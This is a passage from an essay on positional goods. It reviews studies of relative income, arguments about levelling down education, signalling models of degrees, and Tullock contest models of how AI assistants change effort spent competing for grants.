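In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose to earn $50,000, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. But when asked about holidays, most chose four weeks while others had eight over two weeks while others had one. The overspending argument requires this kind of difference, in which relative position matters more for some goods than for others.

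The respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, however, and one school of public health is not a representative sample of people in general. Some may also have doubted that prices would stay the same. A person who earns half as much as everyone else will be outbid for a home by the park, so even someone without envy could sensibly prefer the world with the lower income.

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer matched survey responses from thousands of Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, to earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered reported happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody in an area would be happier if everyone there became richer by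 the same amount.

Luttmer couldn't assign people to neighbourhoods at random, and richer neighbours can also make an area more expensive. He tried to reduce such problems by estimating local earnings from the mix of industries and occupations and by following the same people over time. The effect was also stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours. Higher rents would hurt people whether or not they socialised, so this result suggests that comparison is the cause, but it doesn't prove it, since sociable people may differ from others in other ways.

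A Dutch lottery provided the random assignment that Luttmer's study lacked. Every week the Postcode Lottery draws a postcode, typically covering about 20 households, and pays everyone there who bought a ticket. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Peter Kuhn, Peter Kooreman and colleagues (2011) studied prizes of €12,500 per ticket, plus a BMW for one winner. Among people without tickets, those who lived next door to winners went on to spend more on cars than others did, but they didn't report being less happy.

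The study shows that one household's good luck can change another's spending, but not why. The neighbours might have felt left behind, or they might have seen the new car next door and decided they would like one. The finding on happiness is also hard to interpret, because the winners themselves were no happier about six months later. If the survey missed an effect of winning €12,500 on the winners, it could easily have missed an effect on their neighbours.

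Norwegian tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, and many people looked up their friends' and neighbours' incomes. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29 per cent after the change, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. This happened mainly among people with better internet access, as one would expect if the websites were responsible.

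The Norwegian result concerns the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people, so it doesn't show whether the country as a whole became less happy. Richer people may have gained as much happiness as poorer people lost. The result also doesn't separate people's private disappointment at learning their rank from how others treated them once others could look it up.

Some researchers have found that people benefit from others' success. Andrew Clark, Nicolai Kristensen and Niels Westergård-Nielsen (2009), in *Economic Satisfaction and Income Rank in Small Neighbourhoods*, used Danish records that divide the country into about 9,000 areas. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were more satisfied with their finances. But people were also more satisfied the higher they ranked within their own area. Rich neighbours may bring better streets and useful contacts while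 still making a person feel poor, so a study that measures only the total effect can find either a benefit or a harm.

In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found that Russians during the upheaval of the 1990s were more satisfied when others like them earned more. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested why, comparing such people to drivers stuck in one lane of a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane begins to move, they are pleased at first because they expect their own turn to come soon, and they become angry only if it doesn't.

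Together, these studies give good reason to think that people care about relative income, but they don't give a single value for w. The effect seems to depend on whom people compare themselves with, whether they can see what those others have, and whether they take the others' success as a sign of their own prospects.

### Goods that consist in a rank

Growth can sometimes reduce the harm of a low rank. Cass's example is wealth as a means to self-respect and social inclusion. Of two equally unequal societies, the poor may be much less likely to feel inferior in the one where they have decent housing, schools and healthcare. A society can also weaken the link between wealth and respect, for instance by preventing rich people from buying political influence. Attitudes to wealth can change too. In Maoist China, great wealth brought stigma, and poverty could count as proof of commitment to the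 cause.

Cass calls a good position-sensitive if its value depends on rank only because of how a society happens to work, as with wealth and self-respect. A position-defined good is itself a rank. First place in a race is the clearest example, since a gold medal for everyone who beat a certain time would be a different good.

Several philosophers hold that even people who care only about the badly off, not about equality itself, should want positional goods to be distributed equally or fairly equally, because those at the bottom suffer when others pull ahead. Cass thinks this argument often fails for position-sensitive goods, since growth or a change of attitudes may help the poor more than equality would. Neither remedy can work for a position-defined good, so the argument for sharing it equally is much stronger if the good matters to justice.

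Cass's candidate is civic status, the rank people have as citizens under their society's institutions. Equal civic status has three elements. People must have the goods that make someone an equal citizen, such as the same basic liberties. They must receive these goods because they are equals, not out of pity. And everyone must know this, and know that the others know it. If two societies distribute the same rights but people in one don't know what rights others have, only the society with the shared knowledge publicly ranks its members as equals.

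Civic status is relative, like a place in a ranking. If Sally receives a second vote while every other citizen has one, her status rises and theirs falls. But citizens can all get what they want from civic status when they are tied, because they want the standing of an equal. Runners want to win, so if all eight runners in a race tied, none of them would get what they came for. Everyone can have the option of equal standing at the same time, and adding another equal citizen doesn't reduce it for the others.

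So equal civic status is not zero-sum once people have it, but the transition to it is. When a country abolishes the privileges of its nobility, the nobles drop in rank, just as a runner does when someone overtakes him. Cass claims that equality serves those at the bottom better than any other ranking could, which is compatible with a loss at the top. Equality among citizens can also coexist with inequality towards outsiders. Cass notes in passing that some passports let their holders travel more freely than others. If every country's passport became equally strong, the holders of the strongest would lose their advantage.

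### Can people simply join another hierarchy?

Equal citizens can still differ in fame, skill and wealth. One reply is that this need not trouble anyone, because people can join many separate hierarchies and care most about the ones where they do well. Cass traces versions of this reply to the philosophers John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Christopher Freiman. Rawls observed that people mostly compare themselves with others in the same or similar groups, so differences in wealth are less painful in a society with many clubs and associations. Nozick added that each person can give extra weight to whatever they are good at. Freiman argues that economic growth helps because new groups need money and equipment, and Cass cites the Paralympics and competitive video games as examples.

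Two people competing for status can both come out ahead if each cares more about the contest they win, even though every contest still has a winner and a loser. Suppose Bob beats Sally at chess and Sally beats Bob at swimming, and each win is worth plus one and each loss minus one. If both people give the two activities equal weight, each scores zero. But if Bob cares three times as much about chess and Sally three times as much about swimming, each gains three points for winning and loses one for losing, for a total of two.

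This works for people's opinion of themselves, but less well for other people's opinion of them. If everyone else in town admires swimmers and doesn't care about chess, Sally gets the invitations however highly Bob rates his own chess. Cass similarly objects that a disabled athlete who wins at the Paralympics may gain a great deal of self-respect and still face stigma outside the stadium. People with little money may likewise be seen as less suitable colleagues, friends or neighbours, even if they win a trophy at the local sports club.

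Freiman replies that a diverse society has no single good called social inclusion, only inclusion in particular groups. That seems right about friendship but wrong about a welfare office, where an official decides whom to take seriously and the applicant can't go to another office with different standards. People also can't decide for themselves how much a ranking matters when it controls access to something else. The Clarks may decide that income doesn't matter to them, but the landlord will still rent the home by the park to the highest bidder.

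### Would abundance end the competition?

If a few people owned a machine that could make any product at no cost, the things they made with it might impress others. Once everyone had one, designer shoes would no longer set their wearer apart, because any passer-by could have the same pair by evening. People who still wanted to stand out would have to find something the machine couldn't copy.

Other people's time might still confer status, since each person has only 24 hours of it a day. A suit that took a tailor a month to sew could be a status symbol even if the machine made better ones. The buyer couldn't pay the tailor in goods, because the tailor would have a machine too, but he could offer his own time, or money that buys someone else's. People would then go on working for each other, and they would remain unequal because some people's time would be in greater demand than others'.

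The thought experiment assumes that people will keep seeking status through what they consume, but they might compete more in sport, beauty or popularity, which require few goods. It also assumes that the machine can't copy people. If the machine could produce a second tailor whom buyers regarded as just as good, the tailor's time would soon be no scarcer than the shoes.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from the history of growth. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are today. As food became cheap and people grew richer, they spent the extra money on other things. Imas expects the same to happen with whatever AI systems can produce cheaply. Spending would move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. He includes teachers,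 nurses, therapists, performers and craftspeople in this sector.

Imas notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio is larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He attributes part of this pattern to a desire for things that others want and can't have. He argues that because this desire is comparative, people don't satisfy it quickly. He claims only that workers' share of national income won't shrink to nothing, not that it will stay at its present level.

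His evidence for the desire itself comes from experiments. He writes that anonymous participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that the experimenters would exclude a random group from buying it. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023), the original paper, reports more varied results.

In Imas and Madarász's first experiment, 118 people at a university could bid for a specially designed T-shirt. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die and took the bid sheets from one to three members of a group of four to eight. Those who could still bid offered a median of $5, double the $2.50 in sessions without exclusion, although the paper's introduction describes the increase in willingness to pay as nearly 50 per cent. The experimenter excluded people in front of the whole group, which Imas and Madarász acknowledge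 may have made the effect larger.

Their later online experiments were anonymous. In one, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, chosen at random, had the chance. The median price was 50 per cent higher in the second case. This appears to be the result that Imas's essay describes as nearly doubling. The increase is still large, but about half what the essay suggests.

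In an auction experiment with 274 people, bids for a T-shirt rose when the experimenter excluded people at random, but rose much less when he excluded those who had shown the least interest in it. Imas and Madarász had predicted this difference. In their model, a buyer pays extra for a good when someone who wants it more than she does can't have it. If Sally values the shirt at $5, excluded Bob values it at $9, and she gives half weight to the $4 difference, she will pay $7. Excluding someone who values it at $3 would not raise her bid.

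If the model is right, a good can cause conflict even when producers could supply it to everyone. When Bob gains the option of buying the shirt, Sally's shirt becomes less valuable to her, although there are enough shirts for both. Sellers can also profit from keeping people out, so a good that is cheap to make may still not be available to everyone. In the art-print experiment, a seller whose costs were at least $2 per print would have earned more by turning away 40 per cent of the customers. These were small purchases of T-shirts and prints, however, and it is uncertain how much people would pay for exclusion when buying a house or a car.

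In another experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for human-made and AI-generated art prints, each either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent but that of AI-generated work by only 21 per cent. Imas's explanation is that people think a machine could always reproduce AI work. He gives no number of bidders or margin of error for these percentages, so they are weaker evidence than the results with Madarász.

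Other research finds that people prefer human-made art. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports a bias against work with an AI label, even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. But in experiments that Columbia Business School describes, people didn't value a piece more highly when AI wasn't mentioned. Human authorship seems to have added value only when AI art was there for comparison. If so, human authorship is itself a comparative good, and its premium could grow as AI art spreads.

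The experiments on exclusivity support only part of Imas's argument. A collector may want a print because nobody else can have it, but people often value a nurse's or teacher's attention for itself, not because others go without it. That attention is still rivalrous, since an hour with one pupil is an hour away from another. But it is more like the seashore, which people want for itself, than like a diamond, which people want partly because it is scarce. If people stopped comparing themselves with others, part of the relational sector would therefore disappear and part would survive.

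In a reply beneath Imas's essay, a commenter who is evidently the economist Philip Trammell questions whether spending will move towards people at all. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on performers as a share of income, probably because inventors kept creating new things to buy. This is a serious objection to using what the rich buy today to forecast how a richer society will spend its money. It gives less reason to expect that people will stop comparing goods, because new products can be valued by comparison too. For example, a pair of headphones can seem worse after its owner tries a better pair.

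## Education, credentials and legal representation as means of competing

A lawyer may do Sally much less good if the other side in her lawsuit hires a better one. Her lawyer knows as much law as before, but she hired him to win, and he is now less likely to. Headphones are different, because they still play music when everyone else owns a better pair. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift built their concept of a positional good around contests like Sally's lawsuit in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006).

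In their definition, the holder's place in the distribution affects the good's absolute value. Absolute value is what the good does for the holder, such as helping them win a lawsuit or get a job, and doesn't include the pleasure of being ahead. So even a person who feels no envy has reason to care how much of such a good other people have.

Brighouse and Swift's main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, all of which people use to compete for something scarce. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, notes that doubling everyone's votes would give nobody more power. Brighouse and Swift also include health because it gives people an edge in the job market, although people want it mainly for its own sake.

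A place-value good need not be in fixed supply. In Drissen's example, Ana and Ben both want to lead their political party. Only one of them can, but universities can award any number of degrees. If Ben goes back to university and Ana doesn't, her degree becomes less useful in the contest, even though she knows as much as before. Her degree may also have taught her to enjoy history, and Ben's studies don't affect that. Freiman therefore says that the good in dispute is education as a means to employment, not education as such.

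### The argument for taking from the top

Levelling down here means reducing what some people have without giving it to anyone else. Critics of equality often object that it would require this, because making some people worse off seems pointless if nobody gains. Brighouse and Swift reply that with place-value goods somebody does gain. Their argument has five steps:

1. What a place-value good does for its holder depends on how much of it others have.
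2. A person who has less of it than others therefore gets less from it than she would if everyone had the same amount.
3. Taking some of it from the people above her improves her relative standing, although her own share stays the same.
4. Her share then does more for her, so she is better off in absolute terms, in at least one respect.
5. Benefits matter more, morally, the worse off the people who receive them are.

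They conclude that there is a reason to take from those at the top, even if equality has no value in itself. The fifth step is prioritarianism, a view many critics of equality accept.

In Brighouse and Swift's example, preventing some people from getting doctorates makes a master's degree more useful in the job market, even though it does nothing to educate the people who have one. They don't conclude that governments should ban doctorates, because education has other benefits and an unequal system may leave the people at the bottom better off overall. The abstract of an early version of their paper, which Brighouse announced in the blog post *More on Positional Goods* (2004), also gave the value of fair competition as a separate reason for levelling down.

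### Ten candidates and three good jobs

Tyssedal tests the argument on a society with ten people and three good jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. To add numbers to his example, suppose that the ten have 20, 19, 18, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 years of education, and that employers draw lots to break ties. The table gives each person's chance of a good job.

| What happens to education | Each of the top three | The fourth | Each of the other six |
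|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Every gap shrinks by half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody may study for more than 16 years | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Everybody stops at ten years | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Halving the gaps in education doesn't change any candidate's place, because the order stays the same. Tyssedal credits this point to the philosopher Joseph Heath. The point contradicts the third step of the argument, because taking education from the people above a candidate doesn't improve her place unless she catches up with them.

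A limit of 16 years helps the fourth candidate, who now ties with the three who used to beat her. Her chance rises from zero to 75 per cent. This is the case of the master's degree and the doctorate, and Brighouse and Swift are right about it. But the six candidates with the least education gain nothing, so levelling down has not helped the worst off.

If everyone has an equal education, it no longer helps anyone get a good job, because it no longer distinguishes candidates. Freiman and the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar object that levelling down to full equality destroys the competitive value it was supposed to share out. Employers still have three jobs to fill and must choose by some other method. If they draw lots, the bottom seven candidates each gain a 30 per cent chance of a job, but if they hire their friends' children, the same three people as before may get the jobs.

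Tyssedal says that nobody can know whether the new method will favour those who did badly under the old one. He thinks the mere possibility is too slight a benefit to save the argument. That seems right when the new method is unknown, but too strong when it is a lottery, because a 30 per cent chance of a good job is worth having. Even then, the benefit comes from the lottery, which employers could hold without reducing anybody's education.

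Brighouse and Swift mention lotteries, equal wages and making jobs more equally interesting as ways to weaken the link between education and rewards. Cass suggests milder measures. A law could require employers to ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need, or employers could give more weight to other kinds of experience. He cites the philosopher Debra Satz's observation that people in Sweden can rise to high political office through the labour unions, while elsewhere such offices go almost entirely to people with elite educations. These measures change who gets the good jobs and, unlike levelling down, don't reduce anyone's knowledge.

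### When a smaller gap helps

The ten candidates faced employers who looked only at rank, but in many contests the size of the gap between competitors matters too. Harel Ben Shahar's *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018) calls positional goods ordinal in the first case and cardinal in the second.

Suppose an employer is choosing between the third candidate, with 18 years of education, and the fourth, with 16. The employer interviews both, and each interview is so unpredictable that it adds the equivalent of a die roll, from one to six points, to the candidate's years of education. The higher total wins, and a coin toss decides ties. The fourth candidate gets the job about 22 per cent of the time. If the gap in education shrinks from two years to one, her chance rises to about 35 per cent, although she still ranks below her rival. Heath's point therefore holds only for contests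 that follow rank strictly, and real hiring usually involves some luck.

Legal representation is probably cardinal in this sense, since the size of one side's advantage depends on how much better its lawyer is. Equality also does less damage here than in the job market. When both sides have equally good lawyers, the judge can still decide by the evidence and the law, so nobody needs a new method for choosing the winner. Much the same is true of political donations. Tyssedal agrees that levelling them down is plausible, but thinks the reason is simpler, namely that we want the candidates and their programmes to decide elections, and money interferes with that.

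So levelling down can help people who have less of a place-value good, depending on how the winner is chosen, but it doesn't create anything more to win. The fourth candidate's gain of 13 percentage points comes from the third candidate, and whether the change is an improvement depends on how much more her gain matters than his loss.

Levelling down can also be defended on grounds of fairness. A runner who starts ten metres behind the others has a complaint even if moving them back won't win her the medal. On this view, unequal schooling can be wrong because it makes the competition for jobs unfair, whoever gets them. Harel Ben Shahar, in *Leveling Down in Education*, goes further and argues that levelling down is crucial for justice in education, although it can look irrational or envious at first. This is compatible with her other objection, because levelling down can be justified without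 raising the value of what the worst off already hold.

### Can education create more good jobs?

Tyssedal's example fixes the number of good jobs at three. Freiman objects, as Lee did to Hirsch, that this number can grow, and adds that education can increase it. In his example, Donna has a doctorate and Mary has a master's degree. Donna beats Mary to a post at a research institute, where she finds a cure for cancer. With her new funding, she hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary missed out on. Donna's extra education has improved Mary's prospects, although Mary still ranks below her.

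Freiman admits that the story is far-fetched, but he needs only one possible case to counter Brighouse and Swift's claim that there is "no way" for inequality in such a good to improve the position of those with less of it. He also compares jobs to apples, which are fixed in number on any given morning but not over the years.

The practical question is whether growth would help less educated people like Mary more than levelling down would. If levelling down opens five jobs to them but prevents the creation of six others they could have had, it fails by its own standard. To show how much growth could be lost, Freiman cites an estimate that each additional year of schooling raises economic growth by 0.58 percentage points a year. If levelling down removed a year of schooling per person, growth might fall from 3 per cent to 2.42 per cent. He calculates that a worker starting on $20,000 would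 then lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career.

That figure probably overstates the cost. Few people take doctorates, so preventing some doctorates would lower average schooling by much less than a year. The estimate also comes from comparisons between countries in Eric Hanushek and Ludger Wößmann's *Education Quality and Economic Growth* (2007), which found that the link between years of schooling and growth largely disappeared after accounting for scores on international tests. Growth seems to depend on what people learn, not on how long they spend in school, so the cost of levelling down depends on how much learning it would prevent.

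Cass accepts that the number of jobs can grow, but warns that the supply of good jobs may stay more or less fixed for the foreseeable future. Cass also cautions against assuming that every advantage of an educated elite eventually reaches the poorest. A person who needs a job this year gains little from an industry that will appear in twenty years.

A limit on school spending could also lead parents to spend the money elsewhere. Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, argues that rich parents will favour their own children with or without a cap, and that their money does more for poorer children when they can spend it freely on schooling. This is plausible if the schooling teaches students something that makes them more useful to others, but much less so if it only helps them look better than other applicants.

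### Degrees that only sort people

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can raise its holder's pay even if it teaches nothing useful. Employers can't see in advance who will be good at a job. If people who would do the job well also find studying easier, a degree can signal their ability, because they can earn it with less effort than others.

Suppose half of all workers are able and produce 200 points' worth of goods over their careers, while the other half are less able and produce 100. Employers compete for staff, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A year of study takes effort and time worth 20 points to an able worker and 40 to a less able one, and it doesn't change what either produces. If nobody studies, employers can't tell the two groups apart and pay everyone the average, 150.

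Suppose employers pay 200 to anyone with a three-year degree and 100 to anyone without. An able worker spends 60 on the degree and ends up with 140, more than the 100 she would get without it. A less able worker would have to spend 120 and end up with 80, so he skips the degree and takes the 100. Only able workers get the degree, which confirms employers' belief that it indicates ability, so neither employers nor workers have a reason to change what they do.

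Both groups are worse off than when nobody studied. The less able have lost 50 points each and the able 10. An able worker can't get her 10 points back by skipping university, because employers would assume she was less able. The economy produces the same amount as before, so the average loss of 30 points per worker comes entirely from the studying.

Able workers can also end up better off. If only one worker in ten were able and nobody had a degree, everyone would earn 110. The able worker would gain 30 points by taking a degree, and the other nine would each lose 10. Their loss is a positional externality, because her degree affects them only by changing what employers infer from their not having one.

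With these numbers, any degree length between two and a half and five years would separate the groups in Spence's model. Employers could therefore come to expect four years instead of three without any change in who gets which job. This is one way the longer screening that Hirsch described could arise.

Education that raises productivity, by contrast, increases output even when everyone studies. Suppose three years of study add 150 points to what any worker produces, at the same cost as before, and everyone studies. Employers again can't tell the groups apart, but the average worker now produces 300 points.

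| | An able worker ends up with | A less able worker ends up with | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Able workers take a degree that only sorts | 140 | 100 | 120 |
| Everyone takes a degree that adds 150 to output | 240 | 180 | 210 |

In the last case everyone can study and everyone gains. In the middle case the degree is worth something only because some people don't have it. If the less able got it too, employers would go back to paying everyone 150, and every worker would have paid for three years of study.

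Freiman argues, however, that credentials help employers match people to jobs, which makes the economy more productive and can eventually benefit people with fewer credentials. The example excludes this gain because its workers produce the same amount in any job. If able workers produced far more in demanding jobs, the gain from matching might exceed the cost of identifying them.

Finer sorting isn't always better for the people being sorted, however. Xiao (2024) models positional goods that a supplier can offer at several levels, as schools do with grades. If everyone receives the good at some level, adding levels reduces the recipients' total benefit when the population has an increasing failure rate, which roughly means that people with exceptionally high values are rare. In that case, putting everyone on a single level can serve them best. When the failure rate is decreasing, because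 such people are more common, adding levels increases the total benefit.

Freiman argues that if education were limited to stop people from collecting degrees merely to keep up, applicants would look for other ways to stand out, such as theatre, chess or athletics, which may do less than education to create jobs. He concludes that competing through degrees may be the best of several imperfect options. Whether he is right depends on how much students learn from their degrees and how much the degrees only help employers sort applicants.

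### What a degree is worth when many people have one

Researchers can measure a person's education by years of schooling or by standing relative to others, for example the share of people of the same age who have less schooling. Yossi Shavit and Hyunjoon Park discussed this contrast in 2016, in their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Research in Social Stratification and Mobility* on education as a positional good. The two measures diverge as schooling spreads. A secondary-school certificate that once put someone near the top of their generation may now put them near the bottom.

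Thijs Bol (2015), in *Has Education Become More Positional?*, used international surveys from 1985 to 2007 and found that people's education relative to others' mattered more for their success at work where higher education had expanded more. Durst (2021), in *Education as a Positional Good?*, found signs of the same kind of competition in Germany, even though German schools sort children early into academic and vocational tracks, and countries that do this have fewer people with more education than their jobs require.

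The payoff of a degree seems to depend on how many others have one. In *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987* (1992), Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated that a 10 per cent increase in college-educated workers relative to other workers in the United States would lower their relative pay by about 7 per cent if demand stayed the same. Signalling could produce such a fall, but so could ordinary supply and demand. If more people trained as plumbers, plumbers' pay would fall too, even though the training teaches a useful skill.

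Enrico Moretti's *Estimating the Social Return to Higher Education* (2004) found that when college graduates' share of an American city's workforce rose by one percentage point, wages rose by 1.9 per cent for people who hadn't finished high school, 1.6 per cent for high-school graduates and 0.4 per cent for college graduates. This is the reverse of what we would expect if graduates only pushed past others in the queue for good jobs, since more graduates would then leave everyone else worse off.

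Graduates also move to cities that are already thriving, which could produce the same pattern. Moretti tried to address this partly by comparing cities with and without a college founded under a nineteenth-century federal programme. The comparison helps, but cities with an old college may be unusual in other ways.

In *Human Capital versus Signaling Models* (2001), Kelly Bedard found that American teenagers who lived near a university were more likely to drop out of high school. This is odd if schooling only teaches skills, but signalling can explain it. When a university opens nearby, more of the ablest students go on to it. Employers then think less of people who stop after high school, so the diploma loses value and more students decide not to finish.

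Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared American students who had barely passed the exams required for a diploma with others who had barely failed. The two groups had learned about the same amount, but those who passed were much more likely to have a diploma. The two groups' later earnings hardly differed, so this diploma itself seems to have had little value as a signal. A degree from a famous university might have much more.

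Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, studied a Norwegian reform that lengthened compulsory schooling in different places at different times. They estimated that an extra year of schooling gave the student a return of 7.2 per cent and society a return of 5 per cent. On these figures, about 70 per cent of the student's gain came from being more productive and 30 per cent from signalling. The reform kept teenagers in school a little longer, so the split could be quite different for a law degree or a doctorate.

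### Helping one student

Suppose a tutor raises one student's lifetime earnings by 10,000. If the Norwegian split applied, about 7,000 of this would come from her improved skills, a gain that every student could have at once. The other 3,000 would come from looking better to employers, at the expense of people who now look worse by comparison.

How much of tutoring's benefit is positional depends on what the tutor teaches. A student who learns to read a balance sheet will be more useful in almost any office, even if every other student in the country learns it too. If she practises the tricks of one entrance exam, or has an AI system write her application, she mainly gets ahead of somebody else. A useful test is whether the lessons would still be worth having if all her rivals took them.

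Many lessons that have nothing to do with jobs still benefit students, whatever other people know. A student who learns to enjoy history or follow a political argument, for example, gains something that doesn't depend on anyone else's ignorance. In *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, Kotzee (2013) argues that Brighouse and Swift's case for levelling down fails on its own terms, and that weighing education's positional benefits against its other benefits distracts from what we can learn by considering the other benefits alone.

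A tutor might help the fourth-ranked of the ten candidates overtake the third. She gains the option of a good job and he loses it, while the other eight candidates' options stay the same. If the job is in a hospital and her lessons have made her a better doctor than he would have been, her patients also benefit, but he has still lost his option.

Moving a student up the queue can be fair even when it adds nothing to the total. If the third candidate was ahead of the fourth only because his parents had paid for a tutor, giving the fourth a free tutor removes that unearned advantage. But the third candidate's parents may respond by hiring a second tutor. If the extra lessons only teach exam tricks, both students spend more evenings studying for the same job.

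## How much effort a contest for rank uses up

The two students whose parents keep hiring tutors are in what economists call a contest. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes a contest by its players, the effort each can make, the cost of that effort, a prize, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Election campaigns, lawsuits, lobbying and applications for research grants all fit this description. In all of them, the players make their efforts before anyone knows who will win, and the losers don't get theirs back.

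### Effort as raffle tickets

In a model the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, a player's chance of winning a contest equals that player's effort divided by everyone's combined effort. The contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. If Sally and Bob are the only applicants for a grant, and she revises her application 30 times while he revises his 20 times, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting it.

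Let V be the value of the prize, c the cost of one revision, x the number of revisions a player makes and Y the number all the rivals make together. The player can expect

V × x / (x + Y) − c × x

One more revision adds about V × Y / (x + Y)² to the player's expected winnings. This gain shrinks as x grows, so the player keeps revising until it has fallen to c. If there are n identical players, they all make the same number of revisions, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. The condition then gives

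x = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

Each of the n players pays c per revision, so multiplying the number of revisions each player makes by nc gives their total spending, (n − 1)V/n. Two players together spend half the prize's value, and ten spend nine-tenths of it. The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

| Players | Each spends | All spend together | Each can expect, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
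| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

All this effort leaves the odds the same as if nobody had made any. If two identical players tossed a coin for the grant, each would have an expected net gain of 50 instead of 25. They compete anyway because neither considers how much each revision lowers the other's chance of winning, which is the positional externality here.

The cost of a revision, c, appears in the formula for the number of revisions but not in the formula for total spending. If a new tool halves c for everyone, each player makes twice as many revisions, spends as much as before and has the same chance of winning. Once all the players have doubled their revisions, one more revision adds half as much to a player's chance of winning as it did before, but it also costs half as much, so they stop at the same level of spending.

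### One assistant, then two

Suppose Sally and Bob compete for a grant worth 100 to each of them, and each revision costs 1. Each makes 25 revisions and expects a net gain of 25. Then Sally gets an AI assistant that halves her cost per revision.

Sally now revises until the gain from one more revision falls to 0.5, while Bob still stops when it falls to 1. Under Tullock's rule, this happens when she makes 44.4 revisions and he makes 22.2. Each spends 22.2, and she wins two times out of three. She can therefore expect 66.7 minus 22.2, or 44.4, and he can expect 33.3 minus 22.2, or 11.1. Bob can expect 13.9 less than before, although he writes applications just as well.

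If Bob gets the same assistant, each of them makes 50 revisions at a total cost of 25 and again expects to gain 25, minus the price of the assistant.

| | Sally expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has an assistant | 25 | 25 |
| Only Sally has one | 44.4 − price | 11.1 |
| Only Bob has one | 11.1 | 44.4 − price |
| Both have one | 25 − price | 25 − price |

If Bob has no assistant, getting one raises Sally's expected payoff by 19.4, from 25 to 44.4. If he has one, it raises her payoff by 13.9, from 11.1 to 25. At any price below 13.9, each does better to buy an assistant whatever the other does. At a price of 10, both buy and get 15 each, though they would have had 25 each if neither had bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At prices between 13.9 and 19.4, only one of them buys, and above 19.4 neither does.

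As in Hirsch's auctions, the payment goes to a seller, so society loses only what it costs to build and run the assistants. If the assistants cost nothing and the seller gave them away, Sally and Bob would be neither better nor worse off than before.

The two applicants' combined expected payoff is highest when only one of them has a cheap assistant. It is then 55.6 before paying for the assistant, compared with 50 in the other cases, because a lopsided contest discourages effort. The arrangement that wastes the least is therefore also the most unequal. Even Sally's 44.4 is less than the 50 she could expect from a coin toss.

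With more players, unequal access can push someone out altogether. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that when three players value the prize equally, the one with the highest costs makes no effort if those costs exceed the other two's combined. Suppose Tom also applies for the grant, and each of the three can expect 11.1. If Sally and Bob get assistants that cut their costs by more than half, Tom does best to give up. Sally and Bob can then expect 25 each before paying for the assistants. Tom can still apply, but the option is now worth nothing to him.

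### Entry, luck and close scores

So far the number of players has been fixed. Making entry easier attracts more players, but making revisions easier doesn't, because each player's expected gain, V/n², doesn't depend on c. Suppose qualifying to apply takes effort worth 4, such as time spent learning the funder's rules. People enter until there are five applicants, since each then expects to gain 4 from the contest, which just makes up for the effort of entering. If an assistant cuts that effort to 1, ten people enter. Each has a 10 per cent chance of winning instead of 20, and entry and revisions together use up the entire prize in both cases.

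The legal economist Richard Posner assumed this complete loss in 1975. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* points out that his claim depends on free entry. AI seems to have made entry easier. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports that competition rose sharply on the online contest platforms Kaggle and Freelancer after ChatGPT appeared, though other changes on the platforms may explain part of the rise.

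Players spend less when luck matters more. In a more general version of Tullock's rule, each player's effort is raised to a power before the raffle. With a power of one half, extra effort changes the odds less, and total spending falls by half. Players may spend more if they want to win for its own sake. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, show that spending can look too high or too low for the money at stake if players value the prize at more or less than its monetary worth. If pride makes a grant of 100 worth 150 to both Sally and Bob, they spend 75 between them instead of 50.

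Tullock's rule also assumes that only the ratio of efforts matters, so 50 revisions against 40 gives the same odds as 5 against 4. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that results change considerably if the difference in effort matters instead. For instance, a ten-point lead in an exam may give the same advantage when the scores are 90 and 80 as when they are 50 and 40.

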